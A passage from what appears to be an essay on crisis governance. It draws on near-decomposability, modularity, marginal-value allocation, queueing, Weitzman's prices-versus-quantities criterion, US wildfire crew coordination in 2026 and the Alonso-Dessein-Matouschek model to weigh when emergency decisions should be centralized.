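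Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between their subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature of the whole building.

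If the hospital service is nearly decomposable from the other bodies, the emergency authority doesn't need a report on every ward. It can follow a few totals, such as free beds and days of fuel left, and leave the rest to the service. This would greatly reduce the number of cases that reach the centre, but only if the totals capture what matters to the other bodies.

Simon showed the advantage of stable parts with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and each call forces the watchmaker to put down his work. Tempus builds his watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora first builds units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. A finished unit stays together, so he loses only his work on the current one when he is interrupted.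 He completes 111 assemblies for each watch.

Simon assumed a one-in-a-hundred chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. He calculated that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. Saltzer's (1996) *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, written for an MIT computer engineering course, gives a corrected ratio of 1,973. Simon had used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per completed assembly.

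To get the right answer, let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step. A watchmaker needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average to add one part, and after each failure he has to rebuild everything that came before it in the same assembly. Saltzer's formula for the expected number of steps in an assembly of *k* parts simplifies to

(1/(1 − p)^k − 1) / p.

With *p* at 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to assemble his 1,000 parts. Hora needs 10 to 11 steps for each assembly of ten, so about 1,174 for the whole watch.

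Hora's advantage is large only when the phone rings often. If the chance of a call is one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long. If the phone never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join the separate parts.

A single plan for all four emergencies resembles Tempus's watch if every new event forces the planners to start again. With separate plans, a fire at a substation disrupts the power plan but not the work on patient records. The comparison is loose because plans rarely fall apart completely, the way the watch did, and Simon claimed only that his theories might be relevant to other kinds of systems.

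Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought near decomposability was "a little optimistic". Some connections cut across the hierarchy, and because they are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict. One example is a hospital's dependence on diesel that dealers will not deliver without payment. This hardly matters while the hospital's tanks are full, but it becomes its main concern when they are empty.

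### Settling the rules early

Engineers deliberately create loose links by dividing a product into modules. Langlois (1999) describes modularity as breaking a complex system into pieces that communicate only through standardized interfaces. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* distinguishes this from Simon's idea of near-decomposability. Modules in the strict sense have almost no interdependence, while a nearly decomposable system always keeps some, despite the designer's efforts to remove it.

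Modules can work independently only if somebody has first settled how they will fit together. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, call a module hidden if decisions inside it do not affect other modules. Visible modules contain the design rules that designers of hidden modules must follow for the parts to work together. Designers can later replace a poor solution in a hidden module without disturbing the rest.

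In *Design Rules* (2000), Baldwin and Clark attribute much of the computer industry's innovation and growth to this freedom. Their leading example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. IBM first fixed the rules for how processors, disk drives and other equipment would connect. Separate teams, and eventually other companies, could then design each of these.

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists three purposes of modularity: keeping complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and leaving room for future uncertainty. All three would help an overloaded centre. But a central decision-maker with authority over every unit must set the design rules early on so that later decisions can be local.

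This central decision can be very small. Saltzer describes how 450 million computers on the internet got unique names. A central office that had to approve each name could never have kept up. Instead, the people at the centre created the ending "edu" and let someone else assign the names within it. That person created "mit" and left the next level to the university's network group, which did the same for one of its laboratories. Someone there could then name a machine "ginger" without checking whether anyone outside the laboratory was using the name.

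The cabinet could use a similar approach for the hospitals and the power cuts. It might require the operator to publish each evening's cuts by noon and to change them afterwards only to prevent the grid from collapsing. The hospital service would then send patients only to hospitals that will have power. During the afternoon, neither body would have to guess what the other will do, and neither would need the authority. But the operator would have less freedom to adjust, and on some evenings it would cut power in the wrong places because the noon forecast was inaccurate.

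Writing such rules takes time too. Clark and Baldwin estimate the value of a modular design by adding up the value of its modules' options and subtracting the cost of creating the architecture. In a crisis, the centre has to do this work in the first days, when questions are already piling up and the people there know least. A cabinet that writes its rules before a crisis avoids this problem, but it has to guess which links will matter.

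Old rules can also fail in a new situation because people rely on unwritten knowledge as well. On the podcast The Innovation Show, Clark gave the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that vibrated apart on the test track. The company's decades of unwritten knowledge about fitting the parts of large cars together no longer applied. Similarly, the grid operator and the hospitals may have worked smoothly for years because both assumed, without saying so, that power cuts would last an hour or two.

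### Boundaries in the wrong place

Saltzer lists several arguments against hierarchy, including the difficulty of finding the correct hierarchy among thousands that look equally plausible. Intel ran into this problem with its Itanium chip. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, quote a press account of the project, which employed as many as 500 engineers and other specialists. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the project leader first combined the modules in mid-1996, the chip was far too large to make economically.

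A new manufacturing process solved the size problem. Engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals, but small changes in one module upset the timing in others. One group's improvement could force several hundred people to revise their work.

Ethiraj and Levinthal built a simulation to find out what happens when designers guess the module boundaries wrong. The simulated organization makes 30 yes-or-no choices, which belong to five true modules of six choices each. The choices within a module strongly affect one another's results, and a few weak links connect the modules. The designers don't know this structure and divide the choices into between one and thirty modules of equal size.

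In each period, every module tests a change to one of its choices, picked at random. It keeps the change if its own result improves, even if the other modules' results get worse. Performance can range from 0 to 1 and starts at about 0.5. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 100 times and averaged the results.

After 100 periods, the organization with the correct five modules reached 0.680, and the one with a single module reached 0.663. The organization with thirty modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and made little progress after the tenth period. Organizations with three or six modules did about as well as the one with five, so small errors did little harm, but those with ten or more did significantly worse.

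With too many modules, each one keeps improving its own result and so changes the conditions for the others. Something similar would happen if the cabinet split the decisions about hospitals and power cuts between two bodies and didn't let them share their plans. The operator would keep the power on in the districts where the patients were yesterday, while the hospital service moved the patients to the districts that had power yesterday. This could continue all week, even though both were acting sensibly on what they knew.

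Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers who are unsure of the true structure to err on the side of integration. This was still the better choice when organizations could also copy better modules from one another. The result reversed only when copying was their only way to improve.

The simulation leaves out the load on the centre, so this result alone does not justify giving the emergency authority more to decide. In a single module, the decision-maker weighs the effects on all 30 choices correctly every time, and no queue forms. Ethiraj and Levinthal find two other disadvantages in too much integration. Improvement is slower, since one module tries one change per period while five modules try five. The organization can also settle too early on an inferior design, because no changes in other modules push it to keep searching. The fully integrated organization was clearly behind the five-module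 one after 25 periods, and it took up to 1,000 periods to reach 0.685. That delay may be acceptable in product design but not in a hospital with failing generators.

The cabinet should therefore keep the choice of hospitals and the power cuts together, and perhaps include a decision whose link to them is uncertain, such as diesel deliveries. It has much less reason to merge all four emergencies for fear of missing a link.

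### Signs of overload

An auditor, a journalist or the cabinet's own staff can check for overload without judging whether any decision was right. They need a log of when each question arrived, when somebody opened it and when the answer went out.

The age of the oldest pending decision is often a better warning sign than the average decision time, because a centre that answers easy questions first can have a good average while difficult ones go unanswered. If that age rises by a day every day, the same question is still waiting. The age is more informative when compared with how long an answer stays useful, which may be a few hours for a power cut and several days for a school closure.

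Another sign of overload is a high share of referrals that the centre returns unread. Officials who cannot keep up sometimes protect themselves by asking for another form or sending the question to another department. Frequent returns can also mean that units refer matters they could settle themselves, so the observer should read a sample of the returned cases. The observer should check approvals too. If a minister signs a twenty-page plan two minutes after opening it, the log will show a fast decision even though nobody at the centre considered the plan.

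The strongest sign of overload may be that local units act without waiting for the centre's answer. Few will report this, so an observer has to compare the time of each action with the time of the answer, or ask shift managers how often they went ahead without one last week. Referrals may also fall because people have stopped asking, and the centre can easily mistake this for the crisis easing.

If the units usually chose well and harmed nobody else, the cabinet can give them the right to decide and permanently take that load off the centre. Letting them decide is more dangerous when their choices affect other bodies. For example, the hospital service may still be planning tonight's transfers around a timetable the authority approved yesterday, even though the operator dropped it this morning and drew up its own.

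## Allocating scarce resources that several crises need

Pooled interdependence, the lowest type on Thompson's scale, causes little trouble while there is enough of the shared resource for everyone. With a hundred engineers instead of forty, the hospital service and the central bank could each take as many as they wanted. Because there are only forty, how to divide them is probably the decision the country has the most reason to centralize.

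If the two bodies divide the engineers themselves, they can do it badly even when both act in good faith. The head of the central bank knows what five more engineers would do for the payment system, but could hardly estimate the harm to hospital wards that the bank doesn't run. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an externality.

Direct talks are also harder here than over power cuts. The grid operator and the hospital service both gain when the cuts match patient transfers, so each has a reason to agree. But when the hospital service and the bank divide engineers, one can gain only at the other's expense.

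### Where the next engineers do the most good

An allocator gets the most out of a fixed stock when the last unit sent to each crisis adds the same value. If five engineers would add more at the hospitals than they now add at the bank, moving them raises the total. When no such move is left, the allocation can't be improved. Economists call this equalizing marginal value, where "marginal" means the effect of one more unit.

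Suppose the emergency authority sends out engineers in groups of five and scores what each additional group would achieve.

| Group of five | Points added at the hospitals | Points added at the central bank |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 26 | 25 |
| Third | 22 | 13 |
| Fourth | 18 | 9 |
| Fifth | 14 | 5 |
| Sixth | 10 | 3 |
| Seventh | 7 | 2 |
| Eighth | 5 | 1 |

The authority picks the eight highest numbers in the table. This sends twenty-five engineers to the hospitals and fifteen to the bank, for a total of 188 points. If the bank had reached the engineers first and taken thirty, the total would be 151. The bank's sixth group of five would add 3 points there, compared with 22 at the hospitals.

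The rule depends little on which emergency is worse. A minister who thinks the hospitals matter most might send all forty engineers there, which would give only 132 points. The first five engineers at the bank do more good than any group at the hospitals.

To apply the rule, the authority needs to know how much one more group would add in each place and how much the last group assigned there adds now. It also needs a common scale for comparing patients with payments, and someone has to be politically accountable for that scale. It can leave operations to the two bodies because it doesn't need to know details such as which server the engineers will repair first.

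The two bodies supply the estimates, and both have a reason to exaggerate. If the crisis lasts more than a week, the authority can compare last week's promises with last week's results. It also has to count effects that neither body would report. For example, restoring payments lets diesel deliveries resume, so the engineers' work at the bank also helps the hospitals.

The rule can mislead when small groups achieve nothing. If ten engineers can rebuild the payment system but five can't start, the first five seem to add nothing, so the authority never sends the other five. In such cases, the authority has to compare the value of sending whole groups, such as all ten engineers.

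### Pooling two repair teams

Sharing can also reduce waiting. Suppose each of the two emergencies produces 0.8 repair jobs a day on average, and each has its own team that can complete one job a day. Under the assumptions of the earlier queue formula, a job takes 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 days, on average from arrival to completion.

Now suppose that both teams take jobs from one list. For two equally fast teams, the average time is

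1/(s(1 − u²)),

where *s* is the number of jobs each team can complete in a day and *u* is the share of time the teams are busy. Here *s* is 1 and *u* is 0.8, so the average is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 days. Nobody works faster than before. With separate lists, one team has nothing to do for about 26 percent of the time while a job waits for the other team, and a common list puts an end to that.

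The cabinet may want a central desk to approve each job before a team starts on it. All 1.6 jobs a day then pass through the desk. If the desk can clear *d* jobs a day, each spends 1/(d − 1.6) days there on average. (The formula for the two teams still holds, because jobs leave such a desk as randomly as they arrive.)

| Jobs the desk can clear per day | Average time at the desk | Average time including the repair |
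|---|---|---|
| 1.6 or fewer | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1.8 | 5.0 days | 7.8 days |
| 2.05 | 2.2 days | 5.0 days |
| 3 | 0.7 days | 3.5 days |
| 5 | 0.3 days | 3.1 days |

Pooling saves about 2.22 days per job. The delay at the desk, 1/(d − 1.6), cancels this saving when *d* is about 2.05. A desk that clears two jobs a day can therefore keep up with demand and still leave everybody worse off than if the two teams had stayed separate. The cabinet can avoid most of this delay by letting the teams take the next job without asking. Somebody at the centre could reorder the list every morning, which takes far less time than approving each job.

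The calculation assumes that both teams can do both kinds of job equally well. If unfamiliar systems slow both teams down to an average of 0.91 jobs a day, the gain disappears even without a desk. If neither team can do the other's work, a common list doesn't help. Between these cases, it would usually be safer to let a team take the other's jobs only when it has none of its own.

Pooling works because one team is often idle when the other is overloaded. If hospital jobs rise to 1.1 a day while payments jobs fall to 0.5, the hospital team alone would fall further behind every day, but jobs on the common list would still take 2.8 days on average. If both rise to 1.1, the backlog grows by 0.2 jobs a day with or without pooling, because neither team has spare time. A problem that hits both places, such as a fault in software they share, therefore removes much of the benefit when the cabinet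 is counting on it.

The body with less work may also lose under a common list. Suppose the hospitals send 0.95 jobs a day and the bank sends 0.3. With separate teams, the hospitals wait 20 days on average and the bank 1.43. With a common list, both wait 1.64 days. The country gains far more than the bank loses, but the head of the bank has no reason to agree, so somebody with authority over both may have to impose the common list.

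### Shares, priorities, trades and bids

The cabinet could also fix the shares in advance, say twenty engineers each, instead of judging each request. Both bodies could then plan around a known number, and neither could gain by exaggerating. In the points example, equal shares give 183 points, only 5 fewer than the best division. But fixed shares do badly when the load shifts, because one body's engineers sit idle while the other's jobs pile up.

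A priority rule can adapt to the load without anyone having to decide, but its order can be too strict. Under "hospitals first", the eighth group of engineers goes to a hospital, where it adds 5 points, before the bank gets its first group. Giving each body a minimum before applying the order would avoid the worst of this.

The bodies could start from fixed shares and trade. If five engineers are worth more to the hospital service than to the bank, the service could, for example, offer the bank the use of its generators in exchange. Trading uses knowledge that no central authority has. But the hospital service may have nothing that the bank wants, and the two will ignore effects on anyone outside the deal.

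Trading obligations can also produce the wrong mix of goods. If the cabinet orders ten hospitals and ten commercial banks back online, it would not want a trade that delivers twenty banks. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than quotas that producers may trade when the goods are not perfect substitutes. Tradable quotas are never the most efficient choice when the benefit of each good doesn't depend on the other, or when each makes the other more useful.

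Bidding gives scarce goods to whoever will pay the most. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another and against the federal government for masks and ventilators. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, compared it to fifty states bidding for the same ventilator on eBay. In the short run, factories could make only a limited number of ventilators, so a higher bid mostly changed who got one and how much the seller earned.

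Prices rose steeply, but the rise doesn't measure the damage from competition between the states, because demand had jumped worldwide and a single American buyer would also have paid more. To isolate the effect of competition, we would have to estimate what one buyer would have paid for the same goods in the same weeks. Whether that buyer would have sent the goods to the patients who needed them most is a separate question. We can't settle either question from the governors' complaints.

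Even without such bidding wars, wealth affects who gets a scarce resource. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?* (1974), the American economist Martin Weitzman found that prices work better relative to rationing when needs differ widely or incomes are fairly equal, and worse when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. For public bodies, budgets take the place of incomes. A central bank with a large budget can outbid a hospital for an engineer even when the hospital needs one more urgently.

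### Weitzman's criterion

Sometimes the authority can get more of the scarce resource, not just divide it. It can order fuel dealers to deliver a set number of truckloads, or it can announce a price per load and let them decide how many to deliver. If the authority knew everyone's costs and benefits exactly, either method could produce the same result. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities*, another article from the same year, works out which method is better when the authority lacks that knowledge.

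His measure of the advantage of prices over quantities can be written as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as the quantity grows. It is negative because each extra load is worth less than the one before. C″ is the corresponding rate for cost, and it is positive. σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the cost of one more unit. Prices do better on average when Δ is positive, and orders do better when it is negative. Since the other terms are positive, the authority should set quantities when the benefit of another unit falls faster than its cost rises.

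Suppose each truckload costs 10 dollars more to deliver than the one before, and the authority's estimate of the cost per load is typically off by 100 dollars. If the authority sets a price, the dealers deliver ten fewer loads than planned when the cost is 100 dollars higher than expected, and ten more when it is 100 dollars lower.

Suppose also that each load is worth 40 dollars less than the one before, because hospitals need fuel much less urgently as their tanks fill. Missing the target by ten loads in either direction then costs 2,000 dollars in lost benefit on average. The dealers save 500 dollars by delivering less when deliveries are expensive and more when they are cheap. Δ is therefore −1,500, and the authority should order the loads. If each load were worth only 2 dollars less than the one before, the lost benefit would be 100 dollars, Δ would be +400, and a price would do better.

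Weitzman's example of an emergency is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some aircraft would be better than naming a price, because too few planes would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless. The order would still be inefficient, since the airlines' costs differ. He made a similar argument about factories that run short of a specialized ball bearing, where machines and materials further along the production line stand idle for lack of one part.

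Orders lose some of this advantage when many suppliers have costs that vary independently. A single price leads the cheap suppliers to deliver more and the expensive ones less, and unexpected changes in their individual deliveries partly cancel out. A price may work reasonably well for diesel from two hundred dealers. For the forty engineers, Δ is close to zero because no more can be trained this week at any price. Weitzman thought the choice between prices and orders should then depend on other considerations.

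Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. In a crisis, however, benefits and costs often rise together, which strengthens the case for orders. Icy roads make deliveries more expensive on the same night that hospitals burn more fuel, and a fixed price would then reduce deliveries when they are needed most.

The criterion may also hold for separate regions. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) covers jurisdictions whose pollution harms one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each does best for itself by comparing how fast its own benefits and costs change, but its pollution still harms its neighbours.

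### Weighing spillovers against local differences

Such effects across borders are called spillovers, and economists who study levels of government have long used them to argue for central decisions. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Wallace Oates's 1972 argument that both central and local provision are inefficient. A central government gives every area the same service even though their needs differ, while local governments can fit the service to the area but neglect the benefits to people elsewhere. Oates's decentralization theorem states that local provision is preferable when there are no spillovers.

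Suppose one region has a reliable grid and needs two days of diesel in its hospitals, while another needs eight. A national rule of five days would give the first too much and the second too little. If the regions set their own reserves, each will probably hold too little, because a hospital with power also takes in patients from neighbouring regions during a power cut. The cabinet has to compare the harm from a uniform rule with the harm from reserves that are too small, and the better choice could be different for diesel than for blood or vaccines.

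Oates's argument assumes that the centre treats every region alike. An authority that can set two days in one region and eight in another avoids the loss from uniform treatment, provided it knows enough about each region. It can likewise send twenty-five of the engineers to one body and fifteen to the other. The spillover is as large as it can be, because an engineer can't work in two places, but local knowledge matters a great deal for what the engineers do once they arrive. This favours deciding centrally how many engineers each body gets and letting people there direct their work.

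### How American agencies share wildfire crews

Wildfire agencies in the United States divide scarce crews and aircraft among fires every summer. The country has nine regions, and local units in each fight fires with their own crews and borrow from one another. When a region has assigned everything it has and needs more, the decision moves up to the National Interagency Coordination Center in Boise, Idaho, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Wildfire Response Framework*. A committee of the agencies sets priorities, and the center follows them in moving crews and aircraft around the country.

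The committee's operating plan (National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group, 2026) shows how the committee avoids becoming a bottleneck. It has only four voting members, who represent the state foresters and three federal agencies, along with nine nonvoting regional advisers. It decides by consensus, but a member who still has doubts can record them and let the proposal pass. In votes by text message, an agency that doesn't respond counts as approving once staff have tried to reach it. Protecting human life overrides every other priority. After that, the members consider communities and natural resources, the ability to attack new fires, and cost.

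The regions rank individual fires. According to its handbook, the Northern Rockies Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (2022) ranks fires each evening for the next 24 hours by what they threaten and how likely crews are to succeed. The second criterion brings the ranking closer to marginal value, because sending another crew to a fire that threatens a whole town does little good if no crew could stop it. New fires come first without being ranked, presumably because a small fire that nobody attacks will need many more crews a week later.

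Under the handbook, the regional group does not command the fires or set their strategy and tactics. Each fire keeps its own commander, who decides what the crews do. The group can move crews from one fire to another, but it does so rarely and looks for alternatives first.

In US wildfire response, central control increases with scarcity across five preparedness levels. At level 1, regions manage with little or no outside help. Under the National Interagency Fire Center's *Objectives, Policy and Scope of Operation*, the national group takes over assigning the two most highly qualified types of crew at level 3. At level 4 it assigns all crews, along with the specialist teams that run the largest fires. At level 5 it may manage every firefighting resource in the country. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), fires already occupy at least 80 percent of the country's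 firefighting personnel.

The country reached that level in July 2026. In a July 18 memo, *Management of Suppression Resources at National Preparedness Level 5* (2026), the national group told local units to consult its crew coordinator before committing any crew that had finished its rest days, even to a new fire. Regions could still move crews already working within their borders. On August 11, the 25th straight day at level 5, the group wrote in *National Preparedness Level 5, Day 25* (2026) that the resources in use were near an all-time high.

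Its *NMAC Notes* (2026) for August 13 report 95 large uncontained fires, 43 of them in the Northwest, and 601 crews at work. The group supported keeping one management team on a fire in the Great Basin for up to seven more days, and letting the Northwest fill another request from its own teams. The notes also list 48 unfilled requests for engines and 166 for individual specialists. Under the national rules, the coordination center returns a request it can't fill within 48 hours, so the commander at least knows that no help is coming.

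The management teams were the scarcest resource. In an August 14 memo, *Availability of Interagency CIMTs at PL 5* (2026), the group reported that at times only one team had been available, and occasionally none. Every request for a team had been met so far, but some teams arrived late and others had to stay longer than planned. Rahim (2026) reported in *Firefighting resources are ‘critically low’ in record fire year* that 7.3 million acres had burned by August 18, the most by that date in records going back to 1994. Some fire experts blamed federal job cuts for the loss of experienced managers, whom better allocation can't replace.

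It is hard to tell how much worse the summer would have been without central allocation, since there is no comparable season in which the regions competed for crews. In *A historical analysis of factors driving the daily prioritization of wildland fires*, Nguyen, Belval and colleagues (2026) checked whether officials follow their own rules. They wrote a program that applies California's twelve ranking criteria, and its rankings matched the historical ones well. Threats and damage to buildings, the size of the fire, and evacuations had the most influence. This shows that officials ranked fires consistently, but they can do so and still send crews to the wrong fire.

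The hardest choice at level 5 is whether to move crews that are being held for new fires. Each local unit keeps a minimum number of these crews, and other regions normally can't have them. The July memo allows the coordination center to take them if the national group directs it to. This gives more help to a fire that is already burning, but leaves the district that gave up its crews with fewer people to stop the next fire while it is still small.

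## Deciding who should make choices that must fit together

The timing of a planned power cut and a hospital's schedule can suit both the grid operator and the hospital, or neither, unlike the division of the engineers. Suppose the operator cuts power to the hospital's district for a few hours every evening, and the hospital pauses surgery and dialysis for the same hours. The cut and the pause usually begin at six. On some days the operator would prefer to begin later because demand will peak late, while the hospital would prefer to begin earlier because of the patients it expects. If the cut and the pause begin at different times, the hospital burns generator fuel and the operator has to keep a line to it live.

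Each body therefore has a starting time that suits it best, but both also want to start at about the same time. The two decisions formed a block in the design structure matrix, and the cabinet still has to decide who will make the final choice on them.

### When everyone shares one goal

Economists began to study such problems with team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) describe a team as people who know different things but all act in the interest of the whole organization, and for whom communicating or processing what they hear takes resources.

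The payoffs in Alonso and colleagues' own model can illustrate this. Let θ₁ be the operator's best starting time, in hours after six, and d₁ the time it chooses. θ₂ and d₂ are the same for the hospital. Each body achieves its best possible result minus a loss:

operator's loss = (d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

hospital's loss = (d₂ − θ₂)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The first term is the adaptation loss from starting at a time that doesn't suit local conditions. The second is the coordination loss from the mismatch between the two start times. The coordination need δ can be zero or any positive number. At δ = 1, an hour's mismatch causes each body the same loss as starting an hour away from its own best time. Because the differences are squared, a two-hour difference causes four times the loss of a one-hour difference.

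Suppose δ is 1, the operator's best time is eight and the hospital's is five. If each begins at its own best time, they begin three hours apart and lose 18 points in total. If both begin at 6:30, they lose 4.5. They lose the least, 3.6 points, when the power cut begins at 6:48 and the hospital's pause at 6:12. Beginning at exactly the same time is usually not best, because each body can move a little towards its own best time without causing much of a mismatch.

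Suppose the two best times vary independently around six, each with variance 1/2. If both bodies always begin at six, the average total loss is 1. For a team with δ = 1, the payoffs above give the following averages when neither, one or both bodies report their best time.

| Reports sent | The two bodies decide | A central authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.53 | 0.70 |
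| Two | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When reports take a lot of effort, the two bodies do better without the centre because each already knows its own conditions, while the centre has to be told everything. This may change with many bodies, since each can send one report to the centre instead of talking to all the others.

When the members of a team want the same thing, it doesn't matter who has the formal right to decide, as long as that person has the information. Rantakari (2008) remarks in *Governing Adaptation* that a team model with fixed communication quality has no explicit role for authority. Authority starts to matter when people want different things and adjust what they say accordingly.

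### Adding own-unit bias

Alonso and colleagues assume that each head gives a weight of λ to their own unit's losses and 1 − λ to the other unit's. This own-unit bias ranges from 1/2, where a head cares equally about both units, to 1, where a head cares only about their own. At λ = 0.9, the head of the grid operator treats a loss at the hospital as one-ninth as important as the same loss at the operator.

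The cabinet first decides who will set the two starting times. Each head then learns their own unit's best time, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range around six. Next, the heads simultaneously send one message each. Under decentralization, they write to each other, and each then sets their own unit's time. Under centralization, they write to an emergency authority, which then sets both times, aiming for the lowest total loss.

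Nobody can check the messages, and there is no penalty for sending a false one. Economists call such messages cheap talk. The cabinet also can't bind anyone in advance to use the messages in a particular way.

The authority gives each unit's own best time a weight of

(1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ)

and gives the rest to the other unit's best time. With δ = 1, the weights are 60 and 40 percent. As δ grows, both approach 50 percent, and the authority orders the two bodies to begin together at the midpoint.

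Under decentralization, the operator chooses

d₁ = (λθ₁ + δ × the d₂ it expects)/(λ + δ).

With δ = 1, an unbiased head puts a third of the weight on the operator's best time and two-thirds on what the hospital will probably do. A head with λ = 0.9 puts 47 percent on the operator's best time. Bias therefore moves the two decisions further apart, even when each head knows exactly what the other needs.

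### How the need to coordinate changes what people report

Suppose the operator's best time is eight. Its head knows that the authority will compromise between the two bodies and order an earlier start. If the authority believed whatever it heard, the head would falsely report a time later than eight to bring the compromise closer to eight. The head would also give the hospital a falsely late time, so that the hospital would move its own pause later.

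Alonso and colleagues work out how large this temptation is. Let *b* be the amount by which a head would like the listener to overestimate the unit's distance from the usual time, as a share of the true distance. When the listener is the authority,

b = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ),

and when it is the other unit,

b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ).

For λ = 0.9, the formulas give these values.

| Coordination need δ | Desired exaggeration to the authority | Desired exaggeration to the other unit |
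|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 421% |
| 1 | 42% | 139% |
| 10 | 73% | 86% |
| Approaching infinity | 80% | 80% |

As the need for coordination grows, the authority gives less weight to what suits each body and more to aligning them. Each head expects this and has more reason to exaggerate to the authority. But the operator has less reason to overstate its plans to the hospital, because the hospital now loses more from a mismatch and so takes those plans more seriously.

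In equilibrium, the listener knows about the temptation and is not fooled, but learns only that the true time lies within an interval. The intervals get wider with distance from the usual time. For example, with λ = 0.9, δ = 1 and best times up to three hours from six, the authority can learn at most that the operator's best time is 16 to 53 minutes after six, or 53 minutes to three hours after. The hospital would learn even less, because its last interval runs from 24 minutes to three hours. Both listeners get good information about small needs but poor information about large ones, which matter most.

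The share of the original variance that remains after the message is

S = b/(3 + 4b).

S is zero when messages are fully informative and approaches a quarter when they show only whether a unit wants to start earlier or later than usual.

For any bias above 1/2, heads tell the authority more than they tell each other, because the authority shares some of their concerns and doesn't favour the other unit. This advantage shrinks as the need to coordinate grows. But the authority has to rely on messages for all its information, whereas each head can use full knowledge of their own unit.

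### When centralization wins

The expected total loss under centralization, when the variances add up to 1, is

A + (1 − A)S, where A = 2δ/(1 + 4δ).

A is the loss that would remain even if the authority knew everything, since two different best times can't both be met. Under decentralization, the expected loss is A′ + B′S, where S now refers to messages between the units and

A′ = 2δ(λ² + δ)/(λ + 2δ)²

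B′ = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²)/((λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²).

A′ includes the harm from biased decisions, and B′S adds the harm from poor information about the other unit.

Under centralization with λ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the desired exaggeration is 0.42, so S is 0.42/(3 + 1.68), or about 0.09. A is 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.454. The next table gives this result and five others, divided into the two kinds of loss.

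| Bias λ | Coordination need δ | Who decides | Adaptation loss | Coordination loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | Authority | 0.344 | 0.077 | 0.421 |
| 0.6 | 1 | The two units | 0.302 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Authority | 0.381 | 0.073 | 0.454 |
| 0.9 | 1 | The two units | 0.244 | 0.234 | 0.478 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Authority | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | The two units | 0.015 | 0.140 | 0.155 |

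In all three cases, the authority has the smaller coordination loss and the units have the smaller adaptation loss. Alonso and colleagues prove that this ordering never reverses, whatever the bias and the need to coordinate. Which structure has the smaller total loss depends on which of the two advantages is larger.

Centralization has the lower expected loss only when both the bias, λ, and the need to coordinate, δ, are large enough. If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralization has the lower expected loss for every finite positive δ. If δ is below about 0.193, decentralization has the lower expected loss for every λ above 1/2. The boundary between the regions where each does better follows from a condition in the proof.

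| Coordination need δ | Centralization wins when λ is above |
|---|---|
| Below 0.193 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.61 |

A head at λ = 0.61 gives a loss at the other unit about 65 percent of the weight they give the same loss at their own. The result therefore doesn't require heads to be close to impartial.

On Alonso and colleagues' account, whether to centralize decisions depends on how much each unit's head cares about the others' results, as well as on the need to coordinate. Many people who call for central control assume that a strong enough need to coordinate justifies it. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a summary of the research for general readers, describes the American dispute over a director of national intelligence after the attacks of September 2001. Jim Ramstad, a politician,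 argued that the agencies needed an overall director because they needed better coordination. Joe Galloway, a military consultant to a newspaper chain, replied that some competition and independence were good. Neither addressed how much each agency's head cared about the other agencies' results.

Any gain from decentralization is small when coordination is vital. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, the two totals differ by less than 0.002. At δ = 10, both are about 0.51, and the units' advantage is below 0.0001. The difference is also small in the strongly biased case. At λ = 0.9, the authority's advantage falls from 0.025 to 0.008 as δ rises from 1 to 10. When a mismatch would be disastrous for both bodies, even selfish heads will avoid it, so it matters less who decides.

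### What changes under other assumptions

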